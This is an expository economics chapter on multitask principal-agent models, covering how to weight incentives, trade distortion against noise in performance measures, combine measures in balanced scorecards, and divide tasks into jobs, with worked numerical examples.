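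Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study cases such as a manager who oversees several projects, which may be substitutes or complements. They find that the best contracts are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in the underlying conditions can make the manager's effort collapse. A scheme can therefore fail after the designer has set it correctly, whereas the contractor's effort on care collapses because of a change in pay.

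### If the agent does nothing without pay

A contractor who dislikes even the first hour of work does nothing on a fixed wage. A bonus for punctuality makes him punctual but not careful, and if care is essential, his work is worthless. The homeowner then has to find a way to measure care or do without the job.

A bonus can be worthwhile if care is valuable but not essential. Suppose each hour spent on punctuality adds $50 to the earlier 100·√(t1·t2). If the contractor willingly works 8 hours, a fixed wage gives a surplus of $647 and the best bonus gives $450. If the contractor willingly works no hours, the fixed wage gives nothing and the best bonus gives $50. The bonus is better when the contractor willingly works less than about 1.6 hours.

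A bonus of zero is best for people who already do a good deal of valuable work they aren't specifically paid for. Holmström and Milgrom assume, without measuring it, that contractors and teachers do such work, so anyone designing a real scheme would need to check this first.

### If the homeowner can partly inspect care

Suppose that an inspector can give care a noisy score. By the equal compensation principle, the homeowner must still pay the same rate for an hour of either task, so one rate α has to serve for both. The contractor then bears the noise in both measures, and the best common rate in the example is

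α = 50 / (1 + 25·r·(σ1² + σ2²))

The formula treats the noise in the two measures as unrelated.

| Combined noise, r·(σ1² + σ2²) | Rate on each task ($) | Hours worked | Total surplus ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 450 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 9 | 425 |
| 0.16 | 10 | 8.4 | 410 |
| No usable measure of care | 0 | 8 | 400 |

A poor measure of care reduces the bonuses for punctuality and care by the same amount. In the teacher's case, because essay marks measured thinking skills poorly, the bonus for basic skills fell, but by less than the bonus for thinking skills did.

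The homeowner can also make inspection depend on punctuality. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes appraising the less visible task only when performance on the visible one is high. Here, an inspector might visit only if the contractor finishes on time, and approve a further bonus if the work is good. Finishing on time then earns more, on average, for a contractor who has been careful, because it gives him a chance at the second bonus. The two efforts become complements for the contractor, so the homeowner can again offer strong incentives.

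Sinclair-Desgagné shows that this scheme is optimal if, among other conditions, the agent's prudence is more than three times the agent's risk aversion. Prudence is a standard measure of how much extra a person saves when future income becomes less certain. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, agents' prudence equals their risk aversion, so the result does not cover them. The scheme might still work well for them, but a designer should treat it as an experiment.

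### If the tasks are complements

The teacher's best rate was higher when the tasks were complements. Kaarbøe and Siciliani (2008), in *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance*, reach a similar result in health care for a doctor who provides one kind of quality that a contract can reward and another that it cannot. In their model, which leaves out risk, the best rate with complements is even higher than B1, the direct value of the rewarded kind.

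Kaarbøe and Siciliani's main example is the scheme that the UK introduced for family doctors in 2004. For patients with diabetes, it rewarded practices for recording things like blood pressure and smoking, but not alcohol consumption. They cite a study of 315 practices by Sutton and colleagues, in which the recording of useful but unrewarded factors rose by 10.9 percentage points for the patients the scheme targeted. A doctor or nurse who is already filling in a patient's record can easily ask one more question, so it is plausible that the rewarded and unrewarded tasks are complements here.

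It is less plausible for patients with sudden illnesses, who need separate appointments. Before the scheme began, nearly a third of doctors in a national survey expected care for such patients to get worse. Afterwards, fewer believed that it had, though doctors' opinions are weak evidence about the care.

### If the agent cares about the outcome

Kaarbøe and Siciliani's doctor also cares about patients. Suppose that the home contractor likewise values each dollar of benefit to the homeowner at θ dollars. The contractor now gains θ·B1 from an hour of punctuality in addition to the bonus, and θ·B2 from an hour of care. Working on both tasks requires

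α + θ·B1 = θ·B2 = C′(t1 + t2)

B2 rises as care becomes scarce, which stops the contractor from abandoning care altogether. With θ = 0.1, a bonus of $10 cuts care from 4.1 hours to 1.2 and lowers the value of the work from $410 to $300, rather than to zero.

The best rate is now slightly positive. If we count the contractor's satisfaction as part of the surplus and again ignore risk, it is about $0.23 when θ is 0.1 and $3.80 when θ is 0.5. The best rate is therefore higher for conscientious contractors than for indifferent ones, though still small compared with the $50 that would be best if both tasks were perfectly measurable.

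Kaarbøe and Siciliani also find that a strong bonus can be best when the two kinds of quality are substitutes. This happens when the doctor cares little about patients, and so provides little of the unrewarded quality anyway, and when the rewarded quality is valuable by itself. With the numbers used for one of their graphs, total surplus is 0.245 without a bonus, 0.306 at the best weak bonus, and 0.327 at a strong bonus that eliminates the unrewarded quality. In another of their cases, surplus first falls as the bonus increases, then rises to its maximum at a high bonus. Someone who tried only a small bonus there would wrongly conclude that all bonuses do harm.

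A principal can also choose whom to hire based on their preferences. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, model a manager who divides a firm's resources between two aims and knows more than the firm about what each use will achieve. Strong incentives encourage the manager to use this knowledge but also draw resources towards the aim with the better measure. The firm does best to hire someone who values the poorly measured aim more than the firm does. It can then strongly reward the well-measured aim and reward the other even less than before. A homeowner could do something similar by hiring a perfectionist and offering a bonus for finishing on time.

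Hiring a manager whose preferences differ from the firm's is most useful when the manager has important private knowledge and one aim is much easier to measure than the other. If the measures are perfect or useless, or if the manager has no important private knowledge, the firm does better with a manager who shares its preferences.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the model to explain why companies that promise to protect the environment often give their executives very weak bonuses for doing so. Critics call such promises window dressing. Both explanations predict weak bonuses, so pay data alone cannot distinguish them. It would help to know whether these companies hire executives who already cared about the environment, and whether boards can tell them from applicants who only claim to care.

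### A checklist for choosing zero, weak or strong incentives

1. **Find out what agents do on a fixed wage.** If they do little of the unmeasured task, a bonus has little to damage. Use a strong one if the measured task is worth having by itself. If it is not, look for a measure of the other task before offering any bonus.
2. **Estimate what an extra hour on the measured task replaces.** If it replaces nothing, use the one-task formula. If it makes the other task easier, go higher.
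3. **If it does replace some of the other task, compare the gain with the loss.** Under a fixed wage, a small bonus helps only if B1 is greater than B2·C12/C22. If it is, start with a weak bonus. If it is not, start with none.
4. **Be cautious when time moves freely.** If an hour on one task replaces nearly an hour on the other, and the unmeasured task is essential, pay no bonus unless there is good evidence that agents care about the result.
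5. **Look for a rough measure of the neglected task.** If time moves freely and the measure is good enough to use for pay, reward an hour of either task equally, and raise both rates as the measure improves.
6. **Consider a strong bonus separately.** Work out what the job would be worth if agents dropped the unmeasured task completely, and compare that with the best result from a weak bonus or a fixed wage.

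## Choosing a performance measure: distortion and noise

Each measure so far has recorded a single task, but many real measures respond to several. A salesperson's revenue depends on winning new customers and on looking after existing ones. If these tasks affect revenue in different proportions than they affect the firm's long-run profit, a firm that pays for revenue will get effort on both tasks, but in the wrong proportions. This mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the principal's value is called distortion, and a measure without it is congruent. The firm also has to consider noise, so the least distorted measure is not always the best one to pay for.

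### One measure that responds to two tasks

Let t1 be the salesperson's effort on new customers and t2 the effort on existing ones. The work is worth f1·t1 + f2·t2 to the firm, or f·t for short, where f = (f1, f2) and t = (t1, t2). The measure is x = g·t + ε, where g = (g1, g2), and pay is again a fixed sum plus α times x. The salesperson's cost of effort is (t1² + t2²)/2. With this cost, effort on one task does not raise the marginal cost of effort on the other, and the salesperson does nothing without a bonus, so any loss comes from the measure.

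One more unit of effort on new customers earns the salesperson α·g1 and costs t1, so the salesperson chooses t1 = α·g1 and, likewise, t2 = α·g2. The rate α determines how much the salesperson works, but the split of effort between the two tasks depends only on g, so changing α cannot correct it.

Write f·g for f1·g1 + f2·g2, and |g|² for g1² + g2². Total surplus is then

α·(f·g) − ½·α²·|g|² − ½·r·α²·σ²

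Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate, and putting that rate back gives the surplus it achieves:

α = f·g / (|g|² + r·σ²)

surplus = (f·g)² / (2·(|g|² + r·σ²))

If the firm could dictate effort, it would choose t1 = f1 and t2 = f2, for an ideal surplus of |f|²/2. Without noise, the measure achieves the share

(f·g)² / (|f|²·|g|²) = cos²θ

of that ideal, where θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows from the same point. The share is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of g makes no difference here, because the firm can offset it with the rate. A measure in cents needs a rate one hundredth as large as the same measure in dollars.

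Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1) and the ideal surplus is 1. The firm can choose between two measures. The first is the number of calls to possible new customers, which its phone system counts exactly and which has g = (1, 0). The second is revenue, which has g = (2, 1) because a new contract adds to revenue at once, while a neglected customer may not leave until next year. Revenue also depends on the state of the market.

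| Measure | Best rate | Effort on new customers | Effort on existing customers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, no noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Revenue, no noise | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Revenue, r·σ² = 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Without noise, revenue is a much better measure than calls. But a firm that mistook revenue for value would follow the one-task theory and set the rate at 1. The surplus would be 0.50, no higher than if the firm paid for calls.

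Noise can make the more distorted measure the better choice. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus is the ideal multiplied by a congruity fraction, cos²θ, and a precision fraction, |g|²/(|g|² + r·σ²). For noisy revenue these are 0.9 and 0.5, so the surplus is 0.45 of the ideal. For calls they are 0.5 and 1, so it is 0.5 of the ideal. The call count gives the larger surplus whenever r·σ² for revenue is above 4.

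Gibbons concludes from the same model that alignment matters more than noise, but in his version the agent is indifferent to risk, so noise cannot matter. The better reason to favour alignment is that precise measures are often easy to fake. For example, a salesperson measured on calls can dial a number and hang up. Faking enters the formula in the same way as r·σ², so a faking term of only 0.12 for calls would make them a worse measure than revenue, even though revenue is noisier.

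### Missing work and useless work

A measure can be distorted because it leaves out something valuable or because it includes something worthless. The call count leaves out existing customers. In the opposite case, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so half of what raises the measure is useless. Both cases have a cos²θ of one half, but their best rates differ. With the call count, the best rate is 1, the same as if new customers were the whole job, because (when tasks do not compete) the omission does not make the rewarded work less valuable. With the useless activity, the best rate is one half, because a higher rate also draws more effort into that activity.

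AT&T once rewarded software engineers for the number of lines they wrote, and their programs were longer than necessary. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) takes this example from Prendergast. Padding a program is easier than writing a useful one. If a unit of padding takes a quarter as much effort as a unit of useful code, the engineer pads four times as much as before at any given rate. The best rate then falls to 0.2, and the measure yields a fifth of the ideal, down from a half.

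Some activities that raise a measure do harm. Gibbons recounts that until 1992, Sears paid mechanics in its auto-repair shops based on the profits from repairs customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unneeded repairs, and California officials prepared to close the shops statewide. In the model, misleading customers has a negative f and a positive g. Once a unit of effort spent misleading customers costs the firm as much as a unit spent on honest repairs earns it, f·g is zero and so is the best rate.

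### How the idea developed

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that less than full-strength incentives can be best even for an agent who does not mind risk, if the measure differs from the principal's aim. In Baker's model, this agent learns the day's conditions before choosing effort, and so can work hardest when the measure is easiest to raise instead of when the work is most useful.

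Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) reintroduced noise and combined it with Holmström and Milgrom's multiple tasks. Their article gave accountants the term "congruity" and a method for weighting several measures at once. They used "window dressing" to describe effort that raises the measure but adds no value. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described congruity as the cosine of the angle between f and g, which let him separate distortion from risk and analyze the tradeoff between them. Budde squares the cosine so that the index equals a share of the surplus.

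Other researchers have proposed different indexes. According to Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, a measure is perfectly congruent under all of them exactly when g is a multiple of f. For partly distorted measures, Budde's index is probably the best choice because it has a direct meaning in money.

### Why correlation is a poor guide

A measure that has moved with profit in the past may still be a poor one to reward. Firms are often tempted to reward such measures, a confusion that Gibbons credits Baker with dispelling in a 2000 article. For example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle affects both. But earnings respond only to short-run actions, so a manager paid for earnings has no reason to act for the long run.

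A measure that correlates closely with value can still be a very poor basis for pay. Suppose the value of a salesperson's work is t1 + t2 plus a market shock with a variance of 16. New orders equal t1 plus the same shock and independent noise with a variance of 1. A customer survey gives t1 + t2 plus unrelated noise with a variance of 4. If effort has been steady, past records will show a correlation with value of 0.97 for new orders and zero for the survey. But if the salesperson is risk-neutral, paying for orders achieves half of the ideal surplus, while paying for survey results achieves all of it. With risk aversion of r = 0.25, the surpluses are 0.10 for orders and 0.67 for the survey.

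Past records are a misleading guide to choosing a measure because effort hardly varied while the firm was collecting them, so they show only which measures are affected by the same chance events. They also come from a time when nobody had a reason to inflate the measure. The number of lines in a program may have been a fair guide to an engineer's work until AT&T started paying for it. A designer needs to know how changes in effort affect both the measure and the value to the firm, and finding out usually takes a trial.

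A measure can also track value at first and later stop tracking it. US job training programmes judged their centres partly by whether trainees had jobs soon after leaving, which proved a poor guide to the training's long-run effects. Reward models, the learned scoring systems that stand in for human judgement when developers train AI, can be distorted in a similar way.

### Combining measures

A firm with two measures can change the proportions of effort as well as the total. Suppose that the sales firm pays α1 per call and α2 per unit of revenue. The salesperson then chooses t1 = α1 + 2·α2 and t2 = α2. If revenue has no noise, the firm should set α2 = 1 and α1 = −1. Revenue alone would reward new customers twice as much as existing ones, and a deduction for each call removes the excess. Both efforts are then 1, and the firm achieves the ideal surplus from two distorted measures. (In practice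 the salesperson would start making calls from a private phone. Pairs of measures that need only positive weights are much safer.)

When revenue is noisy, the loss from the noise can exceed the gain from removing the distortion. The next table uses r·σ² = 5 for revenue, as before.

| Scheme | Rate on calls | Rate on revenue | Effort on new customers | Effort on existing customers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
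| Calls only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Revenue only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Best undistorted mix | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Best mix | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The undistorted mix does worse than either measure by itself. The firm can encourage care for existing customers only through revenue, which is risky, so it wants only a little of that effort. Keeping the two efforts equal then holds effort on new customers to the same low level, although the firm could reward that effort without any risk through the call count. The best mix pays for both measures, even though it makes effort more lopsided than paying for revenue alone would.

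Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, analyse this trade-off between the congruity of the overall measure and the risk the agent bears. With one task, a measure that becomes more sensitive to effort should get more weight relative to the others. They find that its weight need not rise when there are several tasks, even if the measure is perfectly congruent, because the best weights depend on how all the measures work in combination.

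Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, proves that a firm can remove distortion with as many measures as there are tasks, as long as no measure duplicates what the others already show about the division of effort. Fewer are sometimes enough. For example, if a salesperson does two kinds of customer work and also trains new colleagues, and all three tasks are equally valuable, the firm needs only two measures, one that responds equally to both kinds of customer work and one that responds to the training.

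Even when a firm has enough measures to avoid distortion, the undistorted mix may not be the best one. Thiele shows that it is best only if the measures' noise matches their responsiveness in a particular way, as when every task is equally costly and has its own measure, and the measures' noise is equal and uncorrelated. If one measure is noisier than the rest, the firm should accept some distortion. The firm can reach the full ideal only with noiseless measures or an agent who does not mind risk.

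#### Balanced scorecards

The best-known attempt to combine measures in practice is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in 1992. It puts financial results beside measures such as customer satisfaction and staff learning, chosen to reflect the firm's strategy. In *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, Budde (2007) defines "balanced" exactly. A scorecard is balanced if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing another measure or the firm's value.

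Budde also requires that no measure can be worked out from the others. Without this requirement, two copies of the call count would pass the test for balance, because neither can change without the other. When a scorecard meets both conditions and the agent does not mind risk, a linear contract can achieve the ideal, and that contract uses every measure.

Kaplan and Norton feared that contracts based on a weighted formula would pay managers well for exceeding a few objectives while falling short on the rest. In Budde's model, with the right weights, this happens only through luck, never because managers have neglected something. But the fear may be justified in real firms. Budde's result depends on every measure in the contract, so leaving one out brings distortion back, and customer or employee surveys are hard to write into a contract that a court could enforce. Kaplan and Norton cite a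 study in which companies had particular trouble quantifying the customer and learning measures.

A firm can still use such measures informally. Budde finds that a discretionary bonus on top of the formal contract may restore the ideal outcome, if the firm cares enough about its future dealings with the agent to keep its promises. Gibbons and Kaplan's *Formal Measures in Informal Management* also discusses contracts that put informal weights on formal measures. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, goes further. According to Gibbons, about half of a worker's pay there is a bonus based on the supervisor's judgement of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

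#### Paying for a better measure

A second measure may cost money to collect. Without noise, a firm should pay at most the increase in cos²θ times the ideal surplus. For the sales firm, switching from calls to noiseless revenue would be worth 0.40.

The corresponding amount is smaller when the agent cannot pay the firm an upfront fee. In Thiele's model of costly measurement, the agent therefore keeps part of the surplus, and the best rate is half that in the formula above. The principal's profit is still proportional to cos²θ, but half as large.

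Thiele also asks whether the firm should buy the new information itself or hire a supervisor to gather it. A supervisor needs incentives too, so hiring one is worthwhile only if the supervisor can measure performance more efficiently than the firm can. Thiele finds that if the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough, hiring one tends to be better than buying the information directly when the existing measure is badly distorted, and worse otherwise. If no better measure is available, Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that the firm can hire someone who already cares about the neglected task.

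### When tasks differ in cost or compete

The angle between f and g gives the right answer only if all tasks are equally costly and do not interact. In other cases, the designer needs to know what the agent would actually do in response to the bonus. Let h be the change in the agent's efforts when the rate rises by 1. (In the notation of the general formula for several measured tasks, h = [Cij]⁻¹·g.) The best rate and the gain in surplus over a fixed wage become

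α = f·h / (g·h + r·σ²)

gain = (f·h)² / (2·(g·h + r·σ²))

Here f·h is how much value rises per unit increase in the rate, and g·h is how much the measure rises. With the simple cost function, h equals g, so the earlier formulas are a special case.

The teacher's test, for example, has f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), the same as the call count, so the angle gives an index of 0.50. Without noise, a bonus on the test achieves a share of 0.50 of the ideal gain when the two kinds of teaching are independent, 0.75 when they are complements (C12 = −0.5), and 0.25 when they are substitutes (C12 = 0.5). As C12 approaches 1, the share falls to zero, which is the home contractor's case. Congruity therefore depends on the people doing the work as well as on the measure. Thiele points out that two managers with different strengths may need different contracts for the same job.

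Budde's example has one valuable task, one worthless task, and a measure that responds equally to both. The angle gives an index of one half. Now suppose the tasks are complements, so doing some of the worthless task makes the valuable one easier. The ideal plan then includes one unit of the worthless task for every two of the valuable one, and the index rises to three quarters.

He then compares this measure with a congruent one that has the same ratio of responsiveness to noise, |g|²/σ². The distorted measure is better if the agent's risk aversion r is above 2. Because the tasks help each other, when both count toward the measure the agent responds strongly enough to raise it a long way relative to its noise.

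Schnedler shows that such cases are normal. Among measures with the same |g|²/σ², a congruent one is guaranteed to be best only if tasks are equally costly and independent. Otherwise the best measure favours the less costly tasks, because a given bonus produces more measurable effort there and so creates less risk per unit of effort. Suppose that one task is nine times as valuable and nine times as costly as another, and that r equals |g|²/σ². By Schnedler's formula, the best measure gives the valuable task only 1.8 times as much emphasis as the other.

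He recommends comparing measures by g·h/σ² instead, which adjusts for how hard the agent finds each task. Among measures with the same ratio, a congruent one is always best. But the designer then has to know this difficulty, which the agent may have good reason to misrepresent.

### Comparing two candidate measures

A trial avoids having to ask agents about their costs, because the formulas with h need only the responses to the bonus.

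1. List what an agent could do to raise each measure, including useless and harmful things, and estimate what each activity is worth to the principal.
2. Try each measure for a while at a modest rate, with similar groups of agents, and keep a third group on a fixed wage.
3. Record how far the measure rises above the fixed-wage group. Then assess separately how far value rises, using inspections or later results that do not affect pay. Divide both by the rate to get g·h and f·h.
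4. Estimate σ² from how much the measure varies from one period to the next when pay and effort are steady.
5. Calculate the gain for each measure and choose the larger. If plausible values of r or of the neglected tasks reverse the ranking, the choice matters less than keeping the rate low.
6. Before dropping the losing measure, check whether a small weight on it would help. In the sales example, adding a little noisy revenue to the call count raised the surplus from 0.50 to 0.58.

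The designer doesn't need to estimate faking separately if it takes the agent some effort. Faking raises the measure during the trial without raising value, so it increases g·h and leaves f·h unchanged, and the formula lowers the rate by the right amount. The third step is the weak point because a short trial will miss damage that takes years to appear, such as customers who leave at the end of a long contract. The designer has to add an estimate of that damage.

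Once the scheme is running, the clearest sign of distortion is a measure that keeps rising while separate checks on value do not. Another possible sign is that most of the improvement comes from the easiest activity, as with AT&T's extra lines of code.

Complaints from people outside the scheme are useful because those people are often the ones harmed. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, paid its salespeople no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 it faced millions of dollars in lawsuits alleging that salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them larger subscriptions.

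A fall in some other kind of work is weaker evidence of distortion. In the early 1990s the business school at the University of Rochester changed how it evaluated and rewarded its staff. Thiele cites a study by Brickley and Zimmerman that found teaching improved significantly and research output declined. The new scheme may have been distorted, or the old one may have been and the school was now getting closer to the balance it wanted. To tell which, the school would have to decide how much research it was willing to give up for better teaching.

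## Dividing tasks into jobs and limiting outside work

Instead of introducing a new reward scheme, the business school at Rochester could have hired some people mainly to teach and others mainly to do research. Dividing the work this way can make a strong bonus safe where it would otherwise do harm.

A school has two teachers who, like the home contractor, care only about their total hours. Each willingly works 8 hours a day, and a longer day costs a teacher 12.5·(hours − 8)² dollars. The teaching is worth 100·√(t1·t2) dollars a day, where t1 and t2 are now the two teachers' combined hours on basic skills and on thinking skills. The school can measure only basic skills, with a test that for now has no noise.

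If both teachers teach both subjects, any bonus for test results leads both to stop teaching thinking skills. The school therefore pays fixed wages and gets 8 hours of each subject, for a total surplus of $800. If one teacher takes all the basic skills and the other all the thinking skills, the school can pay the first a bonus without affecting the second. The best bonus, about $45 an hour, leads the basic-skills teacher to work 9.8 hours and raises total surplus to $845. Perfect measures of both subjects would raise it to $900, so separating the jobs recovers almost half of the $100 lost to imperfect measurement, without any new measure.

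### One person for each task

Holmström and Milgrom study how to divide many small tasks between two identical workers. Each task has its own measure, the noise in each measure is unrelated to the noise in the others, and an hour from either worker is equally useful. A worker's cost of effort depends only on their total hours.

For example, suppose two salespeople look after 40 customer accounts, 20 well measured and 20 poorly measured, and each account needs an hour a week. Working h hours costs a salesperson h²/2 dollars, so the twentieth hour costs about $20. By the equal compensation principle, someone who works 20 hours must earn $20 an hour on every account they handle. At that rate, the risk from luck costs whoever bears it $1 a week for a well-measured account and $9 for a poorly measured one.

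If each salesperson takes 20 accounts, the effort cost is $400 and the risk cost is $200. If they instead share all 40, each spending half an hour on every account, both still work 20 hours and still need $20 an hour on every account. But each one's pay now depends on luck in all 40 accounts rather than 20, so the risk cost doubles to $400, while customers get no more attention than before.

Proposition 5 of the 1991 paper states that, under these assumptions, two people should never be responsible for the same task. The proof generalizes the example. An employer can always divide a set of shared tasks between two people without changing either person's total hours or the total attention each task gets. The rates stay the same, but each task now needs a rate for only one person, so the workers bear less risk. Holmström and Milgrom believe this was the first formal derivation from incentives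 of the old management principle that one person should be responsible for each task.

### Who should get the hard-to-measure tasks

If both salespeople work 20 hours, they need the same rate, and the total cost is $600 however they divide the accounts. Suppose instead that one takes the poorly measured accounts and passes two of them to the other. The first now works 18 hours and needs only $18 an hour, while the second works 22 hours and needs $22. The effort cost rises slightly, to $404, but the risk cost falls to $177 because most of the noise is now in the pay of the person with the lower rate. The total cost is therefore $581.

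According to Proposition 6, if one worker puts in fewer hours than the other, that worker should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure. Under Proposition 7, the employer should make the hours unequal even if the workers are identical, giving one a lighter job with weak incentives and the other a heavier job with strong ones. To rank tasks by how hard they are to measure, the employer rescales each measure so that an hour of effort raises it by one unit, then divides the noise variance by the hours the task needs. A large account, which needs more hours, therefore counts as easier to measure than a small one with the same noise.

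The saving in the example is only 3 percent because every account has a usable measure. Separating tasks matters more when some have no measure at all, as in the school, because a job that combines measured and unmeasured tasks then can't include any bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom concede that their model oversimplifies how employers divide tasks into jobs. When tasks are large, balancing workloads may matter more than grouping tasks by how easily they can be measured. Giving two tasks to different people spreads the risk and lets the employer compare their results if luck affects both tasks in the same direction, but one person should do both if luck affects them in opposite directions. The model also leaves out job rotation and tasks that make each other easier. For example, preparing a lesson on fractions may give a teacher good discussion questions, which would go unused if a colleague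 took over the discussions.

Some tasks cannot be split between jobs. Speed and care are both part of laying each tile, so a homeowner cannot hire one tiler for speed and another for care. An inspector can check the tiles afterwards, which gives the homeowner a measure of care, but the tiler still has to divide attention between speed and care.

### Which outside activities to allow

Employees also have tasks of their own, such as personal phone calls or a side business. Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can forbid such an activity but cannot ration it. For example, an employer can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the day.

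Suppose an hour of selling is worth p = $50 to a firm, which pays the salesperson α for each measured hour. The salesperson also has a side business that brings in $80 an hour at first, and this rate falls by $25 with each hour spent on it. The salesperson works on the side business until the rate falls to α, which takes (80 − α)/25 hours.

Total hours depend only on α, so a ban would shift every hour spent on the side business to selling. The side business therefore adds to total surplus only if its hours are worth more than $50 on average. The salesperson receives this benefit, but the firm can share in it by offering a lower salary. The average here is (80 + α)/2, so the firm should ban the side business if α is below $20.

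Under Proposition 3, the employer should allow exactly those activities whose average hourly value exceeds p, given the time the agent would choose to spend on them. As α rises, the agent cuts the least valuable hours from each activity, so more activities pass the test. When α is $10, the salesperson spends 2.8 hours on the side business, worth an average of $45 an hour. When α is $30, the salesperson spends 2 hours on it, worth an average of $55 an hour. If α equals p, the salesperson leaves selling only for something more valuable, so the firm doesn't need to restrict outside activities.

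A firm can't reliably decide whether to allow an activity from its value alone. At a rate of $10, for example, the firm should allow a one-hour errand worth $60 but ban the side business, even though the first hour of the side business is worth $67.50. The errand ends by itself, whereas the salesperson would spend too long on the side business.

Proposition 4 adds the choice of the rate:

α = p / (1 + r·σ²/S)

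Here S is the extra time the agent spends on the main job when α rises by one dollar. S is larger when the employer allows more personal activities, because a higher α then also draws time away from them. Freedom and strong incentives therefore reinforce each other. The next table shows this for the side business, using the same effort cost as for the teachers.

| Noise in measured selling (r·σ²) | Best rate ($) | Allow the side business? | Hours spent on it | Total surplus ($) |
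|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Yes | 1.2 | 468 |
| 0.04 | 33 | Yes | 1.9 | 435 |
| 0.08 | 25 | Yes | 2.2 | 418 |
| 0.16 | 10 | No | 0 | 410 |

In the last row, the firm could allow the side business and pay about $17 an hour, but the surplus would be only $401.

Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why bureaucracies have rigid rules. An office that cannot measure its staff's work well has to pay them more or less fixed salaries, which give them little reason to keep personal calls short. Banning personal calls is then a reasonable substitute for a bonus, even if a few calls are worth more than the work they displace. This reasoning applies only to rules that stop staff from taking time away from their main job, and only where the office cannot set a workable limit instead.

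The theory also predicts stronger performance pay for people who work from home, which Holmström and Milgrom think fits casual observation. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's study of electronic component makers may provide another example. Firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, where each person's sales were hard to measure. One explanation is that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other companies' products. Another concerns asset ownership, specifically who owns the customers' goodwill.

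### When sharing a task is cheaper

Sharing doubled the salespeople's risk cost because it did not lower the rate either of them needed. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, gets the opposite result by changing one assumption. In his model, each task becomes more tiring as a worker does more of it, but tiredness from one task does not carry over to the other.

The factory worker on a half piece rate makes 50 pieces, at an effort cost of 12.5 and a risk cost of 12.5. Two such workers, each on their own machine, cost 50 in total. If each worker instead makes 25 pieces on each machine, and the cost of effort on each machine is separate, a piece rate of one quarter is enough. Halving a rate cuts its risk cost to a quarter, and there are twice as many rates, so the total risk cost falls from 25 to 12.5. The total effort cost falls by the same amount, so the factory gets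 the same number of pieces for half the cost.

Whether to share a task thus depends largely on why people tire of it. Itoh's assumption suits monotonous work, where a change of task is a relief, while Holmström and Milgrom's suits jobs in which time is the scarce resource. Itoh's *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations* (1991) shows that the best arrangement is either strict specialization or substantial teamwork, so an employer who wants to try sharing should probably not begin with a token amount.

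Luck that affects both workers weakens the case for sharing. If a slow market hurts two salespeople equally, the firm can remove that luck from their pay by rewarding each for beating the other. But then neither has a reason to help, and each gains if the other does badly. In Itoh's model, sharing is better when the two workers' results are weakly correlated, and comparison is usually better when the correlation is high. If the firm can keep the workers apart so that they can't sabotage each other, comparison becomes better at a lower correlation.

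An employer has another reason to pay for joint results when workers can see each other's effort. Suppose two equally risk-averse workers have separate tasks, and each gets half the usual rate on both results. A selfish worker would slack, since half of the reward for extra effort goes to the colleague. If the two can agree on how hard to work and hold each other to it, they will work as hard as they would if each were paid the usual rate on their own result, but the total cost of the risk they bear will be halved. Seeing only each other's results is not enough. Itoh also assumes that the workers always keep such promises, an assumption he calls extreme.

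### When one person should do several tasks

Giving one worker several tasks can be cheaper when the employer cannot fine anyone for failure. In a simple example, each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the worker makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise, and the effort costs the worker $12. A worker with one task needs a $30 bonus for success, so expected pay is $24, and two such workers together cost $48. If one worker does both tasks, the employer can pay $50 only when both succeed. This is just enough to motivate effort on both, and expected pay is $32. The worker risks the whole bonus by neglecting either task, so the employer can pay less above the cost of effort.

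In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) credits this argument to Laux and weighs it against an advantage of narrow jobs. In his model, workers privately learn which tasks will most easily raise their measured performance on a given day. A firm that hires a specialist for each task can choose a rate that suits that task's measure, but it has to pay at least the minimum to more people. The firm does best with specialists if the minimum pay is low, and with at least one broad job if it is high.

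Balmaceda also finds that the case for broad jobs is stronger when tasks are closer substitutes. Workers in his model then shift more readily to the tasks their private information favours, which is useful as long as the performance measure is related to value. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers have no such information and abandon whatever the firm cannot measure. Anyone designing jobs therefore needs to know whether workers usually shift towards the work that matters most at the time.

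Another reason to combine tasks applies to people who work hard to build a reputation. According to Balmaceda's summary, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) review several ways to group tasks. One is to combine tasks that need similar talents, so that future employers can judge ability more clearly from overall performance. If a job mixes unrelated talents, employers learn less about each one from good results, and the worker has less reason to try. Another is to separate conflicting tasks, as when a firm asks different people to argue for and against an investment.

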